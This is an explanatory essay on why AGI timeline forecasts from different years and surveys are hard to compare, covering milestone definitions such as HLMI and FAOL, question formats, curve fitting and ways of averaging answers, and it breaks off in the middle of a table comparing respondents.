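# Comparing AGI timeline forecasts across years: why expert estimates are hard to compare and how to measure the trend

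## What it means to say that AGI forecasts have shortened

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Nobody knows whether or when developers will build it. Researchers have been asking experts to estimate the date since at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. A timeline forecast gives a person's or group's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated milestone. Governments and companies now plan around these forecasts and watch whether the predicted dates are moving earlier or later.

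The usual account is that experts once expected AGI around 2060 and now expect it within a few years. Versions of it appear in both policy research and the press. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert forecasts had moved over five years from mid-century toward the near term. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group it looked at had shortened its estimates. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in the magazine Defense One in November 2026, Croxton wrote that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

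For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and combined their answers into a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) reported that a 2022 survey also gave a 50% chance by 2060, but for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When they asked again in 2023, the year was 2047.

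But 2047 is still close to the middle of the century. In the RAND report, the dates "within years" come from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power, both of which put their central estimates in the 2030s. In the press, they often come from the heads of AI companies. Zhang and colleagues observed that forecasts had been drifting later since 2016, so 2060 was not a long-settled expert opinion either. It remains to be shown that anyone in particular went from expecting AGI in 2060 to expecting it in a few years.

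### A forecast as a distribution over years

Each of the years above is one point in a probability distribution. A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive divides 100% probability among the coming years, and may assign some of it to "never". The years most often quoted are those by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, has published such a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord examined it in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% years were 2027, 2030 and some year after 2050.

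His forecast is a curve that rises steeply to a peak in 2028 and then declines over a long tail. Although 2028 is the most likely single year, he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will arrive by then. His 50% date is about three years after his 10% date, and his 90% date is more than twenty years after his 50% date. Most timeline forecasts are skewed in this way because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late.

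The cumulative distribution, written F(y), is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by year y. If T stands for the unknown year of arrival, then

F(y) = P(T ≤ y).

Ord divided Kokotajlo's probability among American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Adding these up gives F = 0.28 in January 2029, 0.63 in January 2033 and 0.76 in January 2037. The chance of arrival between January 2029 and January 2033 is therefore 0.63 − 0.28 = 0.35. F never falls as y increases. If the forecaster puts some probability on "never", F levels off below 1.

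The median year is the year m at which F(m) = 0.5. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability of 60% has no median year, which makes it difficult to average median years across forecasters.

Readers often mistake the median year for a deadline or a narrow estimate. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* said the 2023 survey suggested that AGI would come by 2040 at the latest. The survey gave a 50% chance by 2047, which leaves an even chance that the milestone comes later or never. When Ord wrote about Kokotajlo's forecast, its median was four years away. Ord argues that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years out. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord counts "consuming point estimates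 and discarding the error bars" among the standard mistakes.

A journalist could truthfully write, from Kokotajlo's single distribution, that expert-level AI may arrive in 2027 or that it may take until the 2050s. The phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" in Croxton's headline refers to the early end of the range experts think possible, while the 2060 figure in the older surveys was a median. Comparing the early end of a new range with an older median will show timelines shortening by decades, even if no forecast has changed.

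A whole distribution has most clearly "shortened" when the new F is at least as high as the old F at every year and higher at some. Real revisions may not meet this condition. Suppose a forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% years were 2030, 2045 and 2080, and a few years later they are 2028, 2045 and 2110. She now thinks both very early and very late arrival are more likely, and her median has not moved. Whether her timeline "shortened" depends on which part of the curve one compares. In practice, people nearly always compare medians, because that is what most sources publish.

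### Who has moved

Even when the milestone and the point on the curve are both settled, "experts expect AGI sooner than they used to" can still describe quite different events.

Saying that AGI forecasts have shortened can mean that the same people changed their minds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The main reason he and his co-authors gave was that AI's ability to write software on its own had advanced faster than they expected. Establishing a change of mind requires two dated forecasts from the same person about the same milestone, which most public remarks about AGI don't provide.

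Saying that forecasts have shortened can also mean that a group's average forecast has moved earlier. The drop from 2060 to 2047 is a change of this kind. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' cumulative distributions, and they surveyed a fresh sample of AI researchers each time. Such an average can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that six of ten respondents give a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and the other four give 60%. The mean is (6 × 20 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 36%. If three of the respondents who gave 20% are replaced in the next survey by three people who give 60%, the mean becomes (3 × 20 + 7 × 60) / 10 = 48%. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average forecast that comes from a change in who is in the group. The mean can also stay the same when everyone changes their mind, if half the group moves earlier and half moves later by the same amount.

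Forecasts may also seem to have shortened because the people quoted are different. The Live Science article cites scientists who in 2019 predicted AGI by 2060, then the researchers who took the 2023 survey, then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thought it might come as soon as 2026. It gives no earlier forecast of Amodei's, so a reader cannot tell whether he ever expected AGI as late as 2060. *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, the Dilmegani analysis behind the article, similarly reports that scientists used to predict about 2060, current surveys of AI researchers point to about 2040, and entrepreneurs predict about 2030. The last two forecasts were made in the same period, so the ten years between them reflect a disagreement between researchers and entrepreneurs rather than a revision by either group.

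Expert forecasts of AGI always span a wide range of dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that even people who share an employer, similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come. A reporter could therefore have written that timelines were shrinking in a year when no expert changed their forecast, by quoting professors first and then company founders with shorter timelines.

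The difference matters to anyone who treats expert opinion as evidence about AI. Informed people usually revise a forecast in response to something specific, such as a new system or a surprising test result. A change in who takes a survey may only reflect who answered the invitation, and a change in which people newspapers quote reflects whom reporters chose to call.

### Where the forecasts come from

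A one-off survey questions one group on one occasion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports one conducted at three AI conferences in 2018. Both surveys asked for the years by which participants saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone, but the milestones differed. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued the early surveys, notes that their participants ranged from people working on AGI to specialists in narrow branches of AI.

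In a repeated survey, researchers ask the same questions of a new sample of the same kind of people each time. Statisticians call this design a repeated cross-section. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The figures 2060 and 2047 in Grace and colleagues' paper come from this survey.

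A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so its organizers can compare each person's new answer with the old one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, sends monthly questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in two LEAP waves about nine months apart.

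On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability on a question and revise it later. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and updates it as they change. A question can stay open for years, and the group of people answering it changes over that time.

Named individuals and small teams also publish forecasts, sometimes as a remark in an interview and sometimes in full. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, posts dated updates. In the latest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is narrower than most definitions of AGI.

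### Six reasons why a published date can move

If one survey reports a median year of 2060 and another, some years later, reports 2045, the difference has six possible causes.

1. The definition. The later survey may have asked about an easier milestone. AI that can do every job can also do most office work, so a consistent forecaster cannot date the office work later. Ord's list of mistakes includes "forecasting very different things while using the same words".
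2. The question format. A fixed-years question names dates and asks for probabilities, and a fixed-probabilities question names probabilities and asks for dates. For a perfectly consistent person the two would trace the same curve, but real respondents are less consistent than that.
3. The method of combining answers. One team may take the median of the respondents' own median years, and another may average their cumulative distributions and read off where the average crosses 50%. The same set of answers can yield two different years.
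4. The people. The later sample may contain more of those who expected AGI early all along.
5. The passage of time. Someone who has always said 2040 was 18 years from AGI in 2022 and 14 years from it in 2026, so a chart of "years until AGI" slopes downward while the forecast stays fixed. Each year that ends without AGI also rules out one of the dates on which the forecaster had placed some probability.
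6. A change of belief. The respondents may have come to think that AGI will arrive sooner than they used to think.

The common claim that AGI forecasts have shortened refers only to the change of belief. The other five causes can move a forecast date earlier even when no forecaster has changed their mind. They can also hide a real change, as when a survey adopts a stricter definition of AGI in the same year that its respondents come to expect AGI sooner.

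Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They call precise dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods, but they regard the direction of movement as robust because forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all moved earlier. This agreement is good evidence to the extent that the methods have different weaknesses, but several of them share some weaknesses. Any chart of years remaining falls as time passes, even if the forecast date stays the same. A surge of public interest in AI can bring new forecasters to a platform and new sources to a reporter within the same few months, and may change who answers a survey. The better test keeps the definition, question, combining rule and people the same, and adjusts for the time that has passed.

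## How the question defines AGI

Researchers who survey AI timelines have never settled on a single milestone. In a 1972 poll, Michie asked how many years remained until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", and 41% of the 123 people who answered chose "never". In 2009, Baum and two colleagues asked 21 participants at a conference on AGI about three milestones. The group gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person) by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. These dates span fifteen years, and a journalist could have reported any of them as the group's forecast for human-level AI. Müller and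 Bostrom describe these early polls in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

### The main definitions

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" in their 2012–13 survey because they wanted wording that experts would not resist. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. These readings differ because a few large occupations employ a great many workers. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The respondents' median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

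ESPAI uses the same term as Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but since its first survey in 2016 has defined it differently, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) called this definition more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's and noted that the earlier surveys should therefore give earlier dates, other things being equal. ESPAI also asks some respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

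In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked newly contacted researchers about a less demanding milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports the survey, defines it as machines collectively performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". The paper calls this human-level machine intelligence, which has the same initials as ESPAI's milestone.

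The Forecasting Research Institute used the term AGI in its April and May 2026 questions to the LEAP panel. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version has a higher standard of performance and no cost limit.

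The AI Futures Project forecasts when narrower events will happen. One is the automated coder, AI worth more to an AGI company than all its human software engineers. Lifland and colleagues define the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Human standard | Cost | What has to exist |
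|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 2012–13 survey | Most professions | A typical human | No limit | A machine able to do the work |
| HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | Every task | Human workers | Lower than a human's | A feasible machine, whether or not anyone uses it |
| FAOL, ESPAI 2023 | Every occupation | Human workers | Lower than a human's | Machines that someone could build |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019 survey | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | No limit | Machines able to do the work collectively |
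| AGI, LEAP 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times a human's | A commercially available system |
| Automated coder | Software engineering at an AGI company | The company's own engineers | No stated limit | AI that the company values above those engineers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | A team of the best human researchers | No stated limit | AI researchers that the company would choose over that team |

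Several of these differences, including whether physical work counts, could move a date by years. HLMI covers plumbing and surgery as well as accountancy, while LEAP's AGI and both of the AI Futures Project's milestones exclude manual work. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, but they put 33 of the survey's 39 narrower tasks within ten years. A forecaster who expects robotics to lag behind software will therefore give LEAP's AGI an earlier date than HLMI.

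The cost limits can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A system that did every job superbly but cost three times as much as a human worker would meet LEAP's cost limit and fail ESPAI's. At ten times the cost, it would fail both but could still satisfy the 2012–13 and 2019 definitions, which set no cost limit.

Some definitions require only that a capable machine be possible, while others require someone to sell it or prefer it. ESPAI instructs respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Under LEAP's definition, a system that a company keeps for internal use does not count as AGI, however capable it is. The same system could already count as a superhuman AI researcher, because that milestone depends on what one company would choose.

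Finally, some forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and ESPAI uses the same phrase for HLMI. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. These forecasts leave out wars, catastrophes or regulation that might delay AI, so they should be earlier than forecasts from people who consider those possibilities.

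### Tasks and occupations in ESPAI

The best evidence that wording matters comes from ESPAI's two questions about human-level performance. In all three surveys, respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation (FAOL) much later than every task (HLMI). But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining tasks into a job adds some difficulty.

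| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The organizers assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the FAOL group contained more skeptics, so the difference probably comes from the questions or from what surrounded them. Because different researchers answered each question, the contradiction is between two similar groups rather than within any one researcher's answers.

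The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw answers, so the statistical method did not create it either. ESPAI's analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the unprocessed responses from 2023. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Other respondents gave probabilities for stated periods. Their median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years, despite the longer period.

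The choice of question can even reverse the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which makes the shortening in that year more credible than if only the HLMI date had moved.

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers. Combined with his other changes to the analysis, this gives a 50% year of 2073. A pooled figure would stop people from picking the date that suits them. But if respondents thought the two questions referred to different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

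### Why the two dates differ

The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap exists, but they offer several possible explanations in the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The researchers first consider a pure framing effect, in which people picture something different when they read "occupations" instead of "tasks". A job may seem to involve judgment and responsibility that a list of tasks leaves out. The researchers concede that how the two terms relate is debatable, so respondents who saw full automation of labor (FAOL) as the harder milestone may not have been confused.

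Another possibility is the assumption about disruption, which ESPAI attaches to HLMI but not to FAOL. Respondents who fear a war or a collapse of research funding would put FAOL later for that reason. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain most of the gap. Take a single forecaster who holds both of the survey's average curves and regards the two milestones as the same event. By Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, this person gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI, assuming no disruption, a 50% chance by 2047. The overall chance by 2051 must be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of success without it:

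0.20 ≥ P(no disruption) × 0.50.

The forecaster must then put the probability of a major disruption to science at 60% or more. Nothing in the survey suggests that AI researchers are that pessimistic.

The order of the questions might also matter. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The 2016 results show that some answers were already late before the question about all occupations. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates and found median estimates of 80 to 124 years for automating the job of AI researcher. The survey's overall estimate for every task was 45 years. Reaching HLMI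 would require machines to master AI research, so the estimate for AI researchers should have been earlier. Asking about an occupation does not always produce a late date, however, since the same people expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years.

The preprint also suggests, based on testing the questions on people, that respondents may include physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Two findings count against this. AI research involves little manual work, yet respondents expected it to be automated very late. And when the 2023 respondents named jobs likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most answers (91) were in "computer and mathematical" occupations, followed by the sciences (77). These researchers seem to have considered jobs like their own the hardest to automate.

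The last suggestion is that people read FAOL as a question about when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues also read it this way in the RAND report, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which respondents were supposed to ignore. If professional analysts can make this mistake with the definition in front of them, some survey respondents probably did too.

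None of these explanations has been tested directly. The organizers could resolve much of this by giving random subsets of respondents the FAOL question with the disruption clause, without the preceding occupations, or with a check on whether they had understood "feasibility". Neither the preprint nor the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports such an experiment. The journal version mentions the disruption clause and the question order but drops the suggestions about physical work and adoption. It also adds a projection based on researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Since the calculation ignores any acceleration and treats each area separately, it gives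 only modest support to the earlier date.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods says that the organizers have kept the questions almost identical from one round to the next. Whatever makes people answer FAOL so differently from HLMI was probably present each time, so it is still reasonable to compare each measure with itself across surveys. Comparing an HLMI date from one survey with an FAOL date from another would introduce an error several times larger than the 13-year change in HLMI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

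### Reasoning from one milestone to another

Forecasts with different definitions can still support a conclusion when one milestone implies the other. Let A be the stricter milestone and B the weaker one, so that any machine that achieves A has also achieved B. Then B cannot arrive after A, and a coherent forecaster's cumulative probabilities must satisfy

F_A(y) ≤ F_B(y) for every year y.

The median year for B is therefore the same as the median year for A or earlier. Now suppose that an old survey asked about B, a new one asked about A, and the new median is the earlier of the two. The medians must stand in this order:

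new B ≤ new A < old B ≤ old A.

Both forecasts have moved earlier, by at least the difference between the two published dates.

In the 2019 survey, the 50% year for Zhang and colleagues' milestone, which covers more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, was 2060. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI, which covers every task, was 2047. Machines that achieve HLMI also achieve the 2019 milestone. If the 2023 respondents' forecasts were consistent, their 50% year for the 2019 milestone would therefore have been 2047 or earlier, at least 13 years sooner than the 2019 forecast.

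This comparison assumes that respondents' answers are coherent, but ESPAI's respondents gave incoherent answers of this kind when they put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. We also don't know what date they would have given for Zhang and colleagues' wording, and the disruption clause makes the 2023 date somewhat earlier than it would otherwise be. The example still supports a real shortening of timelines between 2019 and 2023, but the shortening could be less than 13 years.

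An earlier date for a weaker milestone, by contrast, doesn't show that a forecaster has changed their mind. In Ord's account of March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. In November, he and his co-authors wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. A headline reporting that his AGI forecast had moved three years earlier in eight months would be misleading. AI that equals the best experts at virtually everything would presumably be excellent at AI research too, so he should always have expected the AI researcher first, or at the same time, and could have given both dates without changing his mind. Showing that he did change it requires his earlier forecast for the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues report that he had previously given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before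 2029.

The same reasoning can show that forecasts moved later. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 ESPAI answers with their own method and got 2058 for HLMI, compared with 2060 for their easier milestone in 2019. Taken at face value, a later date for an easier milestone means that forecasts moved at least two years later. The difference was not statistically significant, however, and they described expert opinion as stable. They also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original question again, and those forecasts moved later too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

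In many pairs of definitions, neither milestone implies the other. In 2026, the LEAP panel's median year for AGI was 2050, three years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human labor. LEAP's AGI must be on the market and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, a standard that ESPAI does not set. The 2050 figure is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both of those median views would give AGI only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. Because of these differences, the two dates do not show whether experts' timelines became longer or shorter.

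The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. They define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and for survey evidence on when it will arrive they cite ESPAI's 2047 estimate for HLMI. They acknowledge that the definitions are not identical. Machines that do every task would also do most valuable work, so a consistent respondent who said 2047 for HLMI would expect RAND's AGI by then at the latest, and perhaps well before.

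### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Besides naming a milestone, a question has to specify what respondents should estimate about it. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked for the share of panelists who would choose it.

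Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a polling model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, her chance of winning the election may be 80% or 90%. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario should answer 30% however confident she is in that prediction.

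*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, separates three questions that the report had treated as one: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The institute had asked the third, described the second in a footnote, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

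Even a perfect reasoner would give three different kinds of answer. Take someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if it happens and 20% if it does not. For this person, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

The best estimate of a vote share depends on how the organizers score it. Suppose the same person expects about 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP uses, the best answer is the probability-weighted average, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. If the institute scored absolute errors instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a long survey, in a question that ran to three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the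 panel later said he had misread the question.

The institute's researchers chose this design because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count votes. They also argued that the question can separate a stubborn panelist's own opinion from his view of what his peers will say, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question out of 18. titotal agreed that some questions should be scorable and that the rest of the report was still valid, but replied that a single answer cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and someone who thinks the panel will vote at random could both answer 50%. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the votes.

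By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The new sentence matches what the survey asked, but it is still unclear how respondents understood the question. Some probably gave a probability and others a vote share, in unknown proportions. Bouchard also complained that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose, since even that scenario included household robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. The correction doesn't address this. The 23% is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether experts later came to expect faster progress.

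In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. The event was still a vote, so an expert who expects the technology in 2045 and several years of argument over whether it qualifies should give a date around 2050.

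## How answers become a single year

The year 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI results was calculated from survey answers. Each of 1,714 researchers gave three numbers to say when machines would outperform people at every task (HLMI). The survey's analysts removed faulty answers, fitted a curve to each person's three numbers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Some choices in this process barely affect the final year, while others move it by decades. A hypothetical respondent can illustrate the difference. This person gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 100.

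### Asking for dates or for probabilities

The survey software assigned each respondent at random to one of two formats and used that format throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format, our respondent would see 10%, 50% and 90% and type 10, 20 and 100 years. In the fixed-years format, she would see 10, 20 and 40 years and describe the same curve by typing 10%, 50% and perhaps 70%.

The actual respondents were less consistent. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it in 2057, 34 years away. Each group had about 850 randomly assigned people, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap.

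The unprocessed answers in Adamczewski's report show the same pattern. In the median fixed-probabilities answer, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. In the median fixed-years answer, it took 10 and 40 years to reach those probabilities. The effect is also large for individual jobs. When asked when machines could replace retail salespeople, about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 2043 was only 50%.

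The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the two formats equal weight because the organizers say they do not know which is more accurate. The published year, 2047, therefore falls between the formats' separate results of 2040 and 2057.

Part of the gap may come from people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. In the fixed-years format they can give a low probability for every date, but in the fixed-probabilities format they have to name a year. A few ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway, and the analysts replaced these answers with 100 million years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI will have experiences of its own, also used both formats. It warns that its fixed-probabilities answers may be too early because respondents could not choose "never".

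Misreadings could push the fixed-years answers in the other direction. The probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later, yet 206 people in the 2023 survey gave falling probabilities for at least one milestone. The analysts discarded those 555 answers, along with 117 other answers from these people in which the probabilities added up to 100%. The people who gave those 117 answers were probably dividing 100% among the periods. Someone who made this mistake but always gave rising numbers would have stayed in the data. For example, if someone meant 20% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 50% for the two decades after that, the probability of HLMI within 20 years would be 50%, but the analysts would have recorded 30%. It is unclear how many answers like this remain.

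Other changes to a question's format can affect answers far more. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites this result as an extreme case.

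The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in ESPAI's HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. A survey that used only one format can't be compared directly with ESPAI's combined figure. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, for example, used only fixed probabilities.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three points are not enough to show what a respondent thinks about 2035 or 2060. The analysts need a full curve to combine the two question formats. They also need one to compare surveys, because the fixed-years question asked about 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 survey, and about 2033, 2043 and 2063 a year later.

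ESPAI's analysts use a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Its probability density at t years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k).

The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or compresses it in time. Γ(k) is a scaling factor that makes the total probability equal 1.

Only k and θ can vary, so the analysts can generally make the curve pass through two of a respondent's points but not all three. Our respondent gave 10, 20 and 100 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% points. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 100. A curve through the last two reaches 10% after about one year instead of 10.

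The computer settles on the curve with the smallest total squared error,

L = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is each probability she gave and p̂ᵢ is the probability on the fitted curve. Adamczewski argues that this is the wrong measure. The curve through her first two points has reached almost 100% by year 100, so its squared error there is only about (0.90 − 1.00)² = 0.01. But she gave a 10% chance to HLMI taking more than a century, and the curve has all but eliminated it. In one real case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

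Adamczewski recommends the log loss, −Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)], which heavily penalizes a curve that gives a real possibility a near-zero probability. He also built more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. He informally estimates that the original method fits more than 15% of respondents extremely badly.

Yet neither change affected the combined forecast much, and neither did using several other families of curves. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. Most of the original fits were acceptable, which must help. Also, in the examples he examined, the worst errors were always at a respondent's 10% or 90% point, so they would have little effect on a headline figure based on the 50% point.

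Data cleaning has a similarly small effect. The organizers first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after minor changes to their code and cleaning rules. This kind of processing could easily account for a difference of a year or two between surveys.

### Combining people who disagree

The analysts now have one curve per person, and they could average either the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging the years lets a few extreme answers dominate the result. In 2023, the mean number of years until full automation of labor (FAOL) would have a 50% chance was 784,000, while the median was 70. Roughly 390 people answered in this format, and three answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce a mean that large.

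ESPAI therefore averages probabilities. For each year y, the combined forecast of n people is

F(y) = [F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)] / n.

The main alternative is to take the median probability for each year. We can compare the two methods by grouping our respondent with an optimist, who expects HLMI soon, and a skeptic, who doubts it will come this century.

| Probability of HLMI by | 2033 | 2043 | 2053 | 2073 | 2123 |
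|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our respondent | 10% | 50% | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| Optimist | 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
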